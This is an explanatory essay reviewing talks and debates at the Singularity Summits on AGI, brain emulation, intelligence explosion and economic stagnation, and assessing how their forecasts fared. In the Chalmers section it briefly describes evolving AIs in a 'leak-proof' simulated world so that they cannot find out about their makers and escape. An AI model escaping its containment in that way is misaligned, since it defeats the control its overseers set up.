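Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg worked on what it would mean for a machine to do everything well, rather than one thing, as Watson did. Hutter, who gave a talk called "Foundations of intelligent agents" in 2009, is known for AIXI, a mathematical description of the best possible agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, and rejects those that don't match what it has seen so far. It gives each remaining program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. Then it picks the action with the highest expected reward across all of them, observes the result and starts again.

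The weights are a precise version of Occam's razor. If the agent has seen 01010101, then "repeat 01" is a shorter program than "print these eight digits and then zeros for ever", so AIXI treats 01 as the most likely continuation. No real computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell whether a given one will ever finish. Hutter and several colleagues built a rough approximation that learned to play a simplified version of Pac-Man. Hutter joined DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2019.

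Legg had been Hutter's doctoral student, and the two had already published a formula for intelligence when Legg gave his 2010 talk, "Universal measures of intelligence":

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which could be a maze, a card game or anything else that a computer program can describe. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and Σ means adding up the results for all environments. An agent's intelligence is its average success across all environments, with simpler ones counting for more. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

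The formula captures why Deep Blue was not generally intelligent, since it could score in one environment and hardly any others. Unlike the Turing test, the formula also works for machines that think nothing like people. But nobody can calculate K in general, and its value depends on the programming language. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike showed that even AIXI can perform badly with a badly chosen language, so the measure is less universal than its name suggests. Legg and Joel Veness published a practical version in 2011, which tests an agent on a random sample of short programs. It never became a standard test, and most developers now compare their models on collections of human tasks.

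Legg co-founded DeepMind a few months after the Summit. He is now its chief AGI scientist and leads its technical work on AGI safety, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026).

### Hassabis and the brain's software

Another of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, spoke at the same Summit. He had designed video games before he became a neuroscientist at University College London. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes how Hassabis rejected the two usual routes to AGI. One was symbolic AI, in which programmers write the rules of thought by hand. He believed the brain's methods were too subtle for that. The other was copying the brain's physical network, which he likened to mapping every star in the universe. He thought this approach also focused on the wrong level, like trying to learn how Microsoft Excel works by looking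 at a computer's transistors.

He proposed finding out which algorithms the brain uses and then writing them for silicon, perhaps in a quite different form. Two days before the talk, he said in The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010) that machines lacked, for example, a good way to get from perceptions, such as an image, to abstract ideas, such as what a city is. At the Summit he pointed to evidence that the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them, and suggested that AI should do something similar.

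The first public mention of DeepMind was a small logo on Hassabis's opening slide. He had spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly because he hoped to meet Peter Thiel. DeepMind soon used replay in a program that learned to play Atari games by storing its past moves and training on them repeatedly. This fits his proposal but supports it less than it seems to, because computer scientists had been using replay since the early 1990s.

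DeepMind's later successes support Hassabis's judgement more than his plan to base AI on neuroscience. Its program AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, combined learning with a search through possible moves, and that search has little to do with neuroscience. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for predicting the structure of proteins. In August 2026 he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, as reported in AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). He has also started using the Summit's language, telling an audience at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity".

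### Copying a brain, and switching parts of it on

Anders Sandberg, Armstrong's colleague at Oxford, had defended whole brain emulation, the route that Hassabis dismissed. His 2009 talk was about the plan that he and Bostrom had published in a 2008 roadmap. A laboratory first preserves a brain, slices it very thinly and scans every slice. Software then traces the neurons and their connections through the images and calculates the strength of each connection. Finally, a computer runs the resulting model, attached to a simulated body and surroundings so that it can sense and act.

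The difficulty of emulating a brain depends on how much detail matters. The roadmap estimated that a model of simple firing neurons would need about 10^18 operations a second, and one with detailed electrical behaviour 10^22, or 10,000 times as many. Sandberg thought emulation was 20 years away, according to reports that Andy Ross collected. A year later, Hassabis said AGI by this method was at least 50 years away. Sandberg also warned that if emulation came first, the personality of the person scanned might spread into all later AI.

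Computers reached 10^18 operations a second in 2022, but brain scanning is far behind. In 2024 a large collaboration published the full wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion, about 600,000 times as many. An emulation would also need details of how each neuron responds, which a wiring diagram doesn't fully show. Hassabis's estimate looks much more likely to be right than Sandberg's.

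Ed Boyden of the MIT Media Lab spoke on the same day as Sandberg about controlling neurons with light. He and his colleagues had first done this in 2005, using a gene from a green alga. The gene makes a protein that forms a channel through the cell's surface. Blue light opens the channel, positively charged particles flow in, and the neuron fires. Scientists use a harmless virus to carry the gene into a chosen type of neuron and deliver the light through a thin optical fibre. A different protein, sensitive to yellow light, silences the cell.

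This technique, optogenetics, lets researchers test whether particular neurons help cause a response such as fear, which brain scans cannot do. A scan may show that a group of neurons is active whenever a mouse is afraid, but the activity could be a side effect of the fear. If switching on those neurons makes a calm mouse freeze, they help cause the fear. Optogenetics is now a standard laboratory tool, and in 2021 doctors reported using it to give a blind man some ability to locate objects. It has not been used for the "augmentation" in Boyden's title, which would require giving healthy people gene therapy and a light source in the head.

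### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, gave the 2009 talk "Simulation and the singularity". He doubted that copying brains would lead to superintelligence. According to a *Popular Science* extract on Ross's page, he preferred to let programs evolve in a simulated world and select the cleverest. People would have to make this world "leak-proof", so that its inhabitants couldn't find out about us too early and escape. Kurzweil answered him the same day. According to *The New Atlantis*, he said nobody expected to emulate a brain and stop there, because people would learn how intelligence works from the engineering. The magazine's reporter doubted that copying something at a low level would explain the levels above it.

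Chalmers developed his case in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, which he published in 2010. He used AI for a machine at least as intelligent as a person, AI+ for one more intelligent than any person, and AI++ for one as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI before long, by which he meant within centuries.
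2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to make other intelligent beings, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. An AI+ might also refuse to create something more intelligent than itself.

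Chalmers supported the first premise partly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be intelligent. He added that unguided evolution had already produced human intelligence, so people should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on what he called an extendible method, one that gives better results when people improve it. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but people can't produce much more than that by getting better at it. Emulation may have the same limitation, so he could use it to support the first premise and still prefer simulated evolution as the way to superintelligence.

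Chalmers's third premise, Good's intelligence explosion, depends on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The main objection is again that returns may diminish. If every generation is 10% better than the last, the fiftieth is about 117 times as good as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never passes about 21%.

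Chalmers replied that small differences in ability often have a large effect on what someone can design. His example was Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer with a brain not so different from an average one. He also argued that speed could make up for some of the shortfall. A machine that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person does nearly three years' thinking in a day, even if its successors are hardly any cleverer.

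The point about speed is the stronger of the two. Turing's example shows that one step up in ability can have large effects, but the third premise needs a long series of such steps, and later ones may be harder. Extra speed could transform science without such a series, except where the work has to wait for experiments. Speed alone would not produce AI++, just as a mouse that thought 1,000 times faster would still have only a mouse's intelligence.

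## What did the sceptics argue, and how were they answered?

Most of the sceptics who spoke at the Summits agreed with Kurzweil that machines would probably match human intelligence one day. They disagreed with him about when, by what method and how suddenly it would happen, and several of the arguments included forecasts that anyone can now check.

### Brooks expects no single moment

Rodney Brooks, an MIT robotics professor who had co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, opened the 2007 Summit with a talk called "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event". The science fiction blogger goatchurch (2007) quoted long passages of it in *The Panasonic Professor*. Brooks used the Institute's definition of the singularity, the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, and complained that people imagine it as Hollywood would, by adding one new thing to the present world. He thought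 the world would be very different by the time AGI arrived, and pointed out that he had said "when", not "if".

Brooks gave the example of the Parisians who watched the first hot-air balloons in 1783. *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* (Corwin, 2007) summarises his point as being that they had no grounds for predicting aircraft noise or crowded skies. Brooks expected household robots and brain implants to come before AGI, so people would have changed as well as machines. "We and our world won't be us anymore," he said, according to a news story reposted as *I think I saw this movie* (2007). On this view, there may be no moment at which "they" overtake "us", and people might live through the singularity without noticing.

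This only follows if people change as fast as machines do. Yudkowsky spoke next and described the intelligence explosion, in which machines change faster than people. Even if implants were widespread, a machine that improved itself over a weekend could still take people by surprise.

Brooks also thought AI was about as likely to emerge by accident as somebody was to accidentally build a 747 in the back yard. This is a good answer to films in which the Internet becomes conscious, but a weaker one to the Institute, which worried about people building AI on purpose and giving it the wrong goals. He suggested as well that humans might not be clever enough to build AGI at all, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AGI is a matter of "when", not "if".

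Brooks was also willing to use exponential curves. Lamis (2007), in *Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, recorded his comparison of a robot cart that covered 20 metres in six hours in 1978 with Stanley, Thrun's car, which drove the whole desert race in about the same time. Brooks calculated that the distance had doubled every two years. His arithmetic is right, because the race's 132 miles is about 10,600 times 20 metres, which takes between 13 and 14 doublings in 27 years.

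Brooks's other extrapolation did badly. He assumed that the storage of a $400 iPod, 10 gigabytes in 2003, would double every year. He predicted that one would hold the Library of Congress by 2013 and every film ever made by 2020. His formula gives about 10,000 gigabytes for 2013 and 1.3 million for 2020. Apple never sold an iPod with more than 256 gigabytes, and it discontinued the product in 2022. In a 2017 essay on bad predictions about AI, Brooks himself cited the iPod as a case of exponential growth that stopped because customers had enough storage.

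Since 2018 Brooks has published dated predictions and scored them every January. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) added new ones on subjects including humanoid robots and large language models. Later that year he retired most of the old tables, explaining in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that few dates were left and that many things had gone in directions nobody expected.

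The claim in his 2007 title has no date, so it can't fail in the same way. AI has improved since then through a long series of releases, with no obvious turning point. Brooks (2008) predicted this in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, where he denied that powerful AI would come from a sudden "big bang". But someone who expects an intelligence explosion can reply that it hasn't started yet, and gradual progress so far doesn't rule out a sudden jump later.

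### Horgan against Kurzweil

Both published talk lists name Kurzweil, John Horgan and Glenn Zorpette for the 2008 "Debate on the Singularity". Kurzweil and Horgan seem to have debated each other, since Dharmendra Modha of IBM, who also spoke that day, wrote in *Singularity Summit 2008* that Zorpette moderated. Zorpette was executive editor of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008*. That June, the magazine had published a special report on the singularity, for which IEEE had commissioned Horgan and Brooks.

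Horgan, then 54, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum* that he would love to believe the singularity was near, but that the brain is far too complex for anyone to copy in a computer soon. In particular, nobody had deciphered the neural code, the rules by which patterns of electrical pulses stand for a face, a word or a decision. Without the code, someone with a complete wiring diagram of the brain would be like an engineer with a perfect drawing of a computer chip but no idea what the voltages mean.

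Kurzweil usually answered such objections with his genome project argument, this time applying it to the tools for scanning and modelling brains. But as Horgan pointed out, nobody knew how much of the brain was left to explain.

Neuroscientists still have no general neural code, but they have read particular signals better than Horgan's pessimism would suggest. In 2023 a Stanford team used electrodes in a paralysed woman's brain to turn her attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute. Their software learned the patterns from many examples of her trying to say known sentences, without a theory of what each neuron was doing. Language models also learned to write without anyone decoding a brain, so Horgan's objection now counts mainly against uploading.

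The audience apparently still expected a bend in the curve, although Hofstadter had said there was none. In *Will machines outsmart man?*, Grossman (2008) compared the audience to start-up founders hoping for a "hockey stick", a sales graph that rises gently and then shoots up.

### Kurzweil answers his critics

In 2009 Kurzweil devoted a whole talk, "Critics of the singularity", to answering his opponents. He had already used his Saturday slot to reply to that day's speakers, including the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff. Hameroff and the physicist Roger Penrose had proposed that consciousness depends on quantum computing in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. If they are right, an ordinary computer might never be conscious, however fast it is.

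Kurzweil replied that AI wouldn't need quantum computing to pass the Turing test and that he didn't think quantum phenomena played a part in brain processes. He then wondered whether consciousness might need them anyway. The New Atlantis reasonably found this very odd, since it is hard to see how quantum phenomena could be involved in consciousness but not in the brain.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who spoke at the 2011 Summit, had calculated in 2000 that quantum states in microtubules would collapse in far less than a billionth of a second, while neurons take thousandths of a second to fire. Hameroff disputes the calculation, but most neuroscientists don't accept his theory. Kurzweil was right about the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a human and a program at the same time and then pick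 the human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which ran on ordinary chips, 73% of the time.

That result doesn't settle the other objection that Kurzweil kept returning to, the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but has a rule book for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions and get sensible answers, yet the man understands none of it. Searle concluded that a computer, which also only follows rules, understands nothing either. In his 2005 book Kurzweil answered that the man is only part of the system, and that a single neuron doesn't understand English although its owner does. Searle's answer to this is that the man could memorise the book, and so become the whole system, and still not understand Chinese.

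Philosophers have argued about Searle's Chinese room example since 1980. Neither Searle nor Penrose ever spoke at the Summit, so audiences there heard the example only from people who rejected it.

### One cell at a time

At the 2010 Summit, two working scientists, Terry Sejnowski and Dennis Bray, each gave a talk and then debated whether anyone would soon emulate biological systems realistically. Sejnowski ran the computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, and Bray studied cells at Cambridge. In *Singularity*, the journalist Baker reports hearing them at the end of eight hours of lectures.

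Bray spent half an hour describing how one cell works and what biologists still didn't know about it. He said the brain has about 100 billion neurons and a vast number of connections, whose strength chemicals can alter. He asked how anyone could model a machine on something they did not understand.

Sejnowski showed a simulation of a neuron releasing a chemical signal, set to the music from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He agreed that the complexity was daunting but thought that the growth of computing would let scientists deal with it step by step. He answered Bray's question by arguing that an incomplete model is useful because scientists can learn from its errors what to look for next. On this account, they come to understand the brain by modelling it, so they can't wait until they understand it before they start.

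Bray and Sejnowski disagreed less than the format suggests. In *Brain vs. Machine*, Bray (2011) saw "every reason to be optimistic" about whether machines can do the same mental work as people, but he doubted whether anyone can reproduce brain tissue. Sejnowski remarked in an article for Scientific American that building a cat's or a human's brain might be neither necessary nor desirable, since the world already had plenty of both. He was more interested in what engineers could borrow from brains, for example in radios that adapt to the signals around them.

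Baker raised the same possibility with a comparison to flight. Early aviators studied birds, but the machine that worked was not much like a bird.

Bray has been right so far about emulation. Henry Markram, who led a brain simulation project in Switzerland, said in 2009 that a full simulation of a human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union later backed his plan with a much larger project, which ended in 2023 without producing that simulation. Sejnowski's defence of incomplete models has also proved right, since neuroscientists now use them routinely. Baker's comparison with the aeroplane fits most of what happened in AI, because today's leading systems are based on the brain's general design, a network of simple units, but leave out nearly all the detail that Bray described.

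### How large is the design of a brain?

Kurzweil's 2010 talk, "The mind and how to build one", led to the loudest argument of any Summit, mostly on blogs afterwards. He told the audience that the main criticism of the singularity was that the brain is "too complicated, too magical" to emulate. He answered with a calculation, which Ganapati set out for Wired in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*. Kurzweil argued that the genome contains the design of the brain and is small, so the design must be small too.

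| Step | Kurzweil's figure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the human genome | 3 billion base pairs | Correct to the nearest billion |
| Information at 2 bits a pair | 6 billion bits | Correct, since 2 bits can distinguish four letters |
| The same in bytes | About 800 million | 750 million; 800 million would need 3.2 billion pairs |
| After lossless compression | About 50 million bytes | Too small for lossless compression |
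| Share for the brain | 25 million bytes | Assumes that half the genome is for the brain |
| As computer code | 1 million lines | Assumes 25 bytes a line |

Lossless compression shortens a file while allowing the original to be recovered exactly. The best programs for compressing DNA get a human genome down to roughly 1.6 bits per base pair, or about 600 million bytes. To reach Kurzweil's figure of 50 million, you have to throw away DNA that appears to do nothing. An attendee writing for Science 2.0 criticised the same claim.

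That is reasonable if the aim is to measure a design, and it gives a similar answer. Estimates of how much of the genome matters vary a lot, but in 2014 a group at Oxford put it at 8.2%, or about 60 million bytes. So Kurzweil's total is plausible, although his description of how he got it is wrong. He had also used other totals, including 23 million bytes for the useful information in the genome, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*.

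The biologist P. Z. Myers was furious when he read the report, and he attacked the first premise in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He argued that the genome contains a set of molecular tools and the conditions for when cells should use them, not the brain's design. The brain develops as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings, so anyone who wanted to derive a brain from the genome would have to simulate that whole process.

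He gave the example of a protein called RHEB, a chain of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's method would shrink to about 12 bytes. Biologists can't tell what the protein does from those bytes. They had to find out by experiment that it interacts with several other proteins and helps control how cells multiply. They would need the same kind of knowledge about every other protein in the brain.

Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades, not one. The reporting does seem to have been wrong, since Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010) has the same story with "two decades" and 2030 in place of one decade and 2020. He also said that he had never proposed working out the brain from the genome. He had meant the calculation to answer people who thought that simulating a brain would take trillions of lines of code, and it was one argument among several. He wrote that the genome limits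 the information in the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment".

His second argument was that the brain's structure is repetitive. The cerebellum, which helps people to catch a ball, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. A description of a module and a rule for copying it would be much shorter than a description of every neuron.

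Myers (2010) was not persuaded. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, he wrote that counting the transistors in an Intel chip doesn't tell you how much information there is in Microsoft Word. He accepted that the cortex repeats itself but said that each neuron also has its own shape and connections, which matter and which the genome doesn't specify. He also complained that Kurzweil had given no figure for how much of the brain scientists already understood, without which "exponential" means little. A penny in the bank also grows exponentially, but it would have to grow by about 150% a year to make anyone a millionaire in 20 years.

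The chip is not a very good analogy. Word's complexity came from programmers, who wrote it and then added it to the machine, but nobody installs a finished program in a newborn baby. If the extra information in a baby's brain comes from neither the genome nor the surroundings, it is hard to say where it comes from.

The neurologist Steven Novella made a better objection in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). The environment helps to build the brain, so no brain exists before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs light to develop properly, and the language areas need exposure to language. Kurzweil's limit therefore applies to something that never exists. This undermines the calculation more than the hope behind it, because an engineer who knew the rules of development could give an artificial brain a camera and a microphone without having to write down everything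 they picked up.

I think the greater problem is that a short description can be extremely hard to find. A few lines of code can print the digits of pi indefinitely, but someone who had never heard of pi and had only a long stretch from the middle might study the digits for years without guessing the code. Kurzweil seems to have known this. In the Edge piece he estimated that the brain's connections hold a million times more information than the genome, and explained that the genome specifies processes that start at random and then organise themselves. The size of the genome is some evidence that a compact set of rules exists, but not that anyone will work them out by a given date.

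Novella thought the date was the weakest part. Reading the last tenth of the genome was no harder than reading the first, so faster machines finished it early. But understanding the brain may get harder at every step, in which case exponentially better tools would produce only steady progress. He gave speech recognition as an example of a technology that had stalled, but neural networks greatly improved it within a few years of his post.

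The forecasts from this argument now stand as follows:

- Modha estimated that simulating a brain would take a computer capable of at least 36.8 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second), which Ganapati reported was at least three years away. China's Tianhe-2 passed that figure on its peak speed in 2013. The hardware arrived on time and the simulation didn't follow.
- Myers predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to put an unknown protein's sequence into a computer and get back a complete account of its functions. He was right, and it still can't be done. But he had also mentioned that nobody could predict how a protein folds, and late in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold did so for most single proteins.
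- Kurzweil's date of 2030 for reverse-engineering the brain has more than three years to run. He promised only an understanding of its basic principles, which Novella considered vague enough for Kurzweil to declare victory at any point.

### Has innovation slowed down?

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, disputed the acceleration itself. His 2011 talk shared its title with *The Great Stagnation*, a short book he had published that January. In it he argued that the United States grew rich on things it could do only once: settling free land, sending clever but uneducated children to school, and spreading inventions such as electricity and the car. By about 1973 most of these gains were gone, and the incomes of ordinary families have grown slowly since. The Internet was an exception, but it gave people a lot of free entertainment and few jobs.

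Norvig had made a similar point in 2007 with his figures for steady world growth, and added that life expectancy wasn't accelerating either. Kurzweil replied that GDP misses improvements in quality, an answer Bailey considered excellent. An Apple II with 48 kilobytes of memory cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 dollars, when a far better iMac cost $1,149. But American statisticians had been adjusting computer prices for quality since the 1980s, so the official figures already included some of this improvement. Better, cheaper computers also don't help families whose biggest costs are housing, health care and college.

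After his talk Cowen debated Vassar, who was running the Summit. MIRI has a recording of the talk but no recording or transcript of the debate. Vassar was defending a conference built on accelerating change, but Thiel, one of its founders, shared Cowen's belief that progress outside computing had slowed. Cowen had dedicated the book to Thiel and the economist Michael Mandel.

Productivity growth over the next few years fit Cowen's claim of stagnation. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year between 2005 and 2019, roughly half the rate of the previous ten years. In 2020 he began to write that the stagnation might be ending, and productivity growth was above 2% in 2024. A couple of good years are too few to judge by, since the late 1990s boom lasted nearly ten years and then faded. The two claims can also both be true, because computing can improve exponentially while the economy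 as a whole does not, if computers are bad at what people spend most of their money on.

### Mitchell and the barrier of meaning

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and a former student of Hofstadter's, gave the last sceptical talk, "AI and the Barrier of Meaning", in 2012. The phrase comes from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever crash through that barrier. Mitchell later gave a lecture at MIT with nearly the same title, *Artificial Intelligence and the "Barrier of Meaning"*. Its abstract explained the phrase as a belief that people actually understand the situations they are in and AI systems don't. The systems' internal representations leave out the rich meanings that people use when they see, talk and reason.

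Mitchell's complaint differs from Horgan's and Bray's. A faster computer or a better brain scan would not satisfy her, and a system could do very well at a task and still fail her test. She had in mind mistakes like Watson's answer of "Toronto" in the category of US cities, which a person who understood the question would not have made.

Kurzweil had given his own account of meaning shortly before her, in "How to Create a Mind". He described the cortex as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers, with low levels detecting strokes, higher ones letters and words, and the highest qualities such as irony. If he was right, meaning emerges at the top of a tall enough hierarchy, and there is no separate barrier to cross.

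Mitchell (2020), in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, still held that even the most advanced systems lacked a humanlike understanding of the concepts people were trying to teach them. Language models have improved enormously since, and they now correctly handle many of the examples that once showed a lack of understanding. Researchers disagree about what this implies. In a 2022 survey of specialists in language processing, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. Some of them would answer differently today. But part of the disagreement is about what "understand" means, which better models can't resolve.

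### Dates for AI itself

Bailey recorded Voss's forecast at the 2007 Summit that AI would arrive within ten years, and quite likely within five. It had not arrived by 2017. Bailey also recorded Kurzweil's forecast, made by video link, that within 15 years a $1,000 laptop would have enough computing power to simulate the human brain. In 2022 such a laptop managed roughly 10 trillion operations a second, about a thousandth of what a brain needs according to Kurzweil's 2005 book.

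Kurzweil also expected AI before 2030. In 2002 he made a related bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The rules require long interviews with several judges, so GPT-4.5's five-minute conversations don't win it for him. The bet is still open, and Kurzweil looks much more likely to win than he did when Hofstadter laughed at his graphs at Stanford.

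### How much opposition did the organisers allow?

The organisers gave sceptics prominent places on the programme. Brooks gave the opening keynote in 2007, and Bray and Cowen each had a debate as well as a talk. Corwin, who doubted much of what she heard, found the 2007 Summit academic and serious in tone.

Few sceptics spoke at the summits. Of the 127 talks in the seven years, about seven argued against some central part of the singularity idea: those by Hofstadter, McKibben, Brooks, Norvig (in 2007), Bray, Cowen and Mitchell. Doctorow's could be counted as an eighth. Kurzweil gave seven talks by himself, not counting his closing remarks in 2006. In 2008 the only declared opponent was Horgan, who shared a session with Kurzweil but, unlike him, had no talk of his own. The 2009 programme had no declared opponent, and Kurzweil described the critics' views himself. He overran by 20 minutes on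 the Saturday, when no other speaker went over time, and Forbes (2009) reported wild applause when he took the stage.

Two well-known professional sceptics spoke at the summit, the magician James Randi in 2010 and Michael Shermer, founder of *Skeptic* magazine, in 2011. But Randi talked about scientific consensus and Shermer about the progress of civilisation.

Most of the other speakers argued neither for nor against the forecast of a singularity. Scientific American described the Summits as a mixture of advocates and scientists working on subjects such as robot cars and gene therapy, and a talk on gene therapy doesn't test the forecast. Other speakers assumed the forecast was right. In 2008 the economist James Miller discussed how people would behave once they expected a singularity within 20 or 30 years. He thought they would take better care of themselves and sign up to have their bodies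 frozen, according to *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008).

Some objections hardly came up at the Summits. After McKibben, nobody seems to have given a talk arguing that the goal itself was a mistake. Alfred Nordmann, a German philosopher, was in the same IEEE Spectrum report as Horgan and Brooks but never spoke at a Summit. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he argued that the sheer boldness of the singularity story made people set aside their disbelief.

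Military AI came up mainly because an audience member asked whether anyone should be developing AI for the American government at all. Brooks had already said that his company had 1,000 robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, none of them armed, and that it was time to add rules about robots choosing their own targets to the Geneva Conventions. He answered that scientists had faced this question since Leonardo da Vinci and that it had nothing to do with AI in particular.

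The Institute's own claims were challenged less than Kurzweil's. None of the three formal debates was about whether advanced AI would be dangerous or whether Friendly AI was the right response, although the Institute had critics among its own associates. Goertzel spoke at every Summit from 2007 to 2010 and had been the Institute's director of research. In October 2010, about ten weeks after the last of those talks, he wrote in a long blog post called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)" that nobody at the Institute had ever set out a rigorous argument that AGI without a proof of its friendliness would almost certainly kill everyone.

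## What did investors say, and who met whom?

Peter Thiel spoke at the Summits in 2007, 2009 and 2011. The Institute, which he helped to fund, worried that AI would arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe, but Thiel came to worry more that technological progress would be too slow.

### Betting on a future with two extremes

On the Sunday morning of the 2007 Summit, Thiel gave a talk called "Financial Markets and the Singularity", in which he asked how an investor should deal with a future that could go extremely well or extremely badly. He thought people underestimated both possibilities. The extremes ranged from the biggest boom ever to a future with nothing left to invest in.

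Thiel advised investors to ignore the bad extreme, in which the world ends. *Peter Thiel Explains How to Invest in the Singularity* (2007), a news report on the talk, describes his example of someone who puts everything into gold and hides it. He argued that when the world ends there will be nothing to buy, and some humans or robots will probably have taken the gold anyway. In a video that Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017) recommended, he said that people who correctly predict the end of the world "will still not make a lot of money".

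Suppose, for example, that there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, a 20% chance of a huge boom and a 60% chance of ordinary growth. A safe investment returns $1.50 for every dollar unless there is a catastrophe. A wild one returns $8 in the boom and nothing otherwise. On average, the safe one returns $1.20 and the wild one $1.60. If the chance of catastrophe rises to 60% and the other two chances halve, the averages fall to $0.60 for the safe investment and $0.80 for the wild one. The wild investment is still better by the same ratio, so the risk of catastrophe makes no difference to the choice.

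This is right for an investor who can't do anything about the catastrophe. It also means that investors have little financial reason to find out how likely it is, and that rising share prices are poor evidence of safety. But Thiel went further and said the best investments would be the most aggressive bets on the singularity. Whether that is true depends on how much the bets pay and how often they succeed. If the wild investment in the example returned $5 instead of $8, the safe one would be the better choice. The example also leaves out milder disasters, such as a war or a depression, after which hidden gold could be very useful.

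Thiel thought markets had been making such bets for 30 years, either directly or indirectly, such as through globalisation. Japan was developing "fifth generation" AI computers in the 1980s, and he said its stock market was worth more than all others combined at its peak in 1989. (Its true share of the world total was nearer 45%.) He wondered whether investors at the top of the Internet boom in March 2000 had seen further than anyone, because they understood that the old economy was doomed in the long run. He concluded that most booms would turn out to be fake, but that one had to be real, "or the world is going to come to an end".

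Thiel's argument is too broad, because almost any boom can count as a bet on the singularity. His list of busts included Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. The fund had bet that small price differences between similar bonds would shrink, which had very little to do with superhuman intelligence.

Axios cited the talk, which Thiel gave months before the financial crash, as evidence of his foresight. But his own hedge fund, Clarium, went from managing more than $7 billion in mid-2008 to less than a tenth of that three years later, after heavy losses and withdrawals. Thiel had expected volatile markets, but a hedge fund also has to predict which way prices will move and when.

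He was more cautious about the singularity itself when Bailey interviewed him between sessions for Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*. He declined to give it a probability, and said that if Moore's law stopped tomorrow, the hopes for AI might be "deferred by centuries". He still thought people should take it seriously, arguing that people in the early twentieth century could not have given a probability for a communist revolution either, but would have done well to worry about one.

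In the same interview, Thiel explained why he gave money to the Institute. He wanted his philanthropy to support work that would help everybody but that no company could profit from, because the benefits were too widely spread or 20 to 40 years away. That fits the argument about gold, because an investor can't easily make money from preventing the end of the world. Bill Joy, a computer scientist, had proposed giving up the most dangerous technologies, but Thiel answered that "evil people" would then develop them. He wanted free countries to "hit the accelerator really hard" instead.

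### Too slow, not too fast

Thiel began his 2009 talk, "Macroeconomics and Singularity", by asking the audience to vote on seven worries. Andy Ross's page lists all seven, and The New Atlantis estimated the show of hands for five.

| Worry | Hands raised |
|---|---|
| The singularity happens and robots kill everyone | About 10% |
| Biotech terrorism | 30% |
| Nanotechnology escapes and eats all organic matter | No estimate |
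| A nuclear war between Israel and Iran spreads | 20% |
| A totalitarian world state | 15% |
| Runaway global warming | No estimate |
| The singularity takes too long | 30% |

Only about one person in ten chose the danger that the Institute existed to prevent. The last option got laughter and applause, but some people chose it seriously. Notaro (2009) wrote in *Singularity Summit Coverage* that he had raised his hand for it "with all seriousness", because an explosion of intelligence could solve most of the world's other problems.

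Thiel agreed that delay might be the most dangerous of the seven. He said that decades earlier, Americans had expected to become rich and bored, yet real wages had not risen since 1973 and people were working longer. According to Khan, he also pointed to the science fiction of the 1950s to show how little the world had changed. Thiel called the financial crisis a technology crisis rather than a housing crisis. He argued that all credit is a claim on the future, which works only if people in the future are rich enough to repay it, and that there had been too little technological progress to meet those claims.

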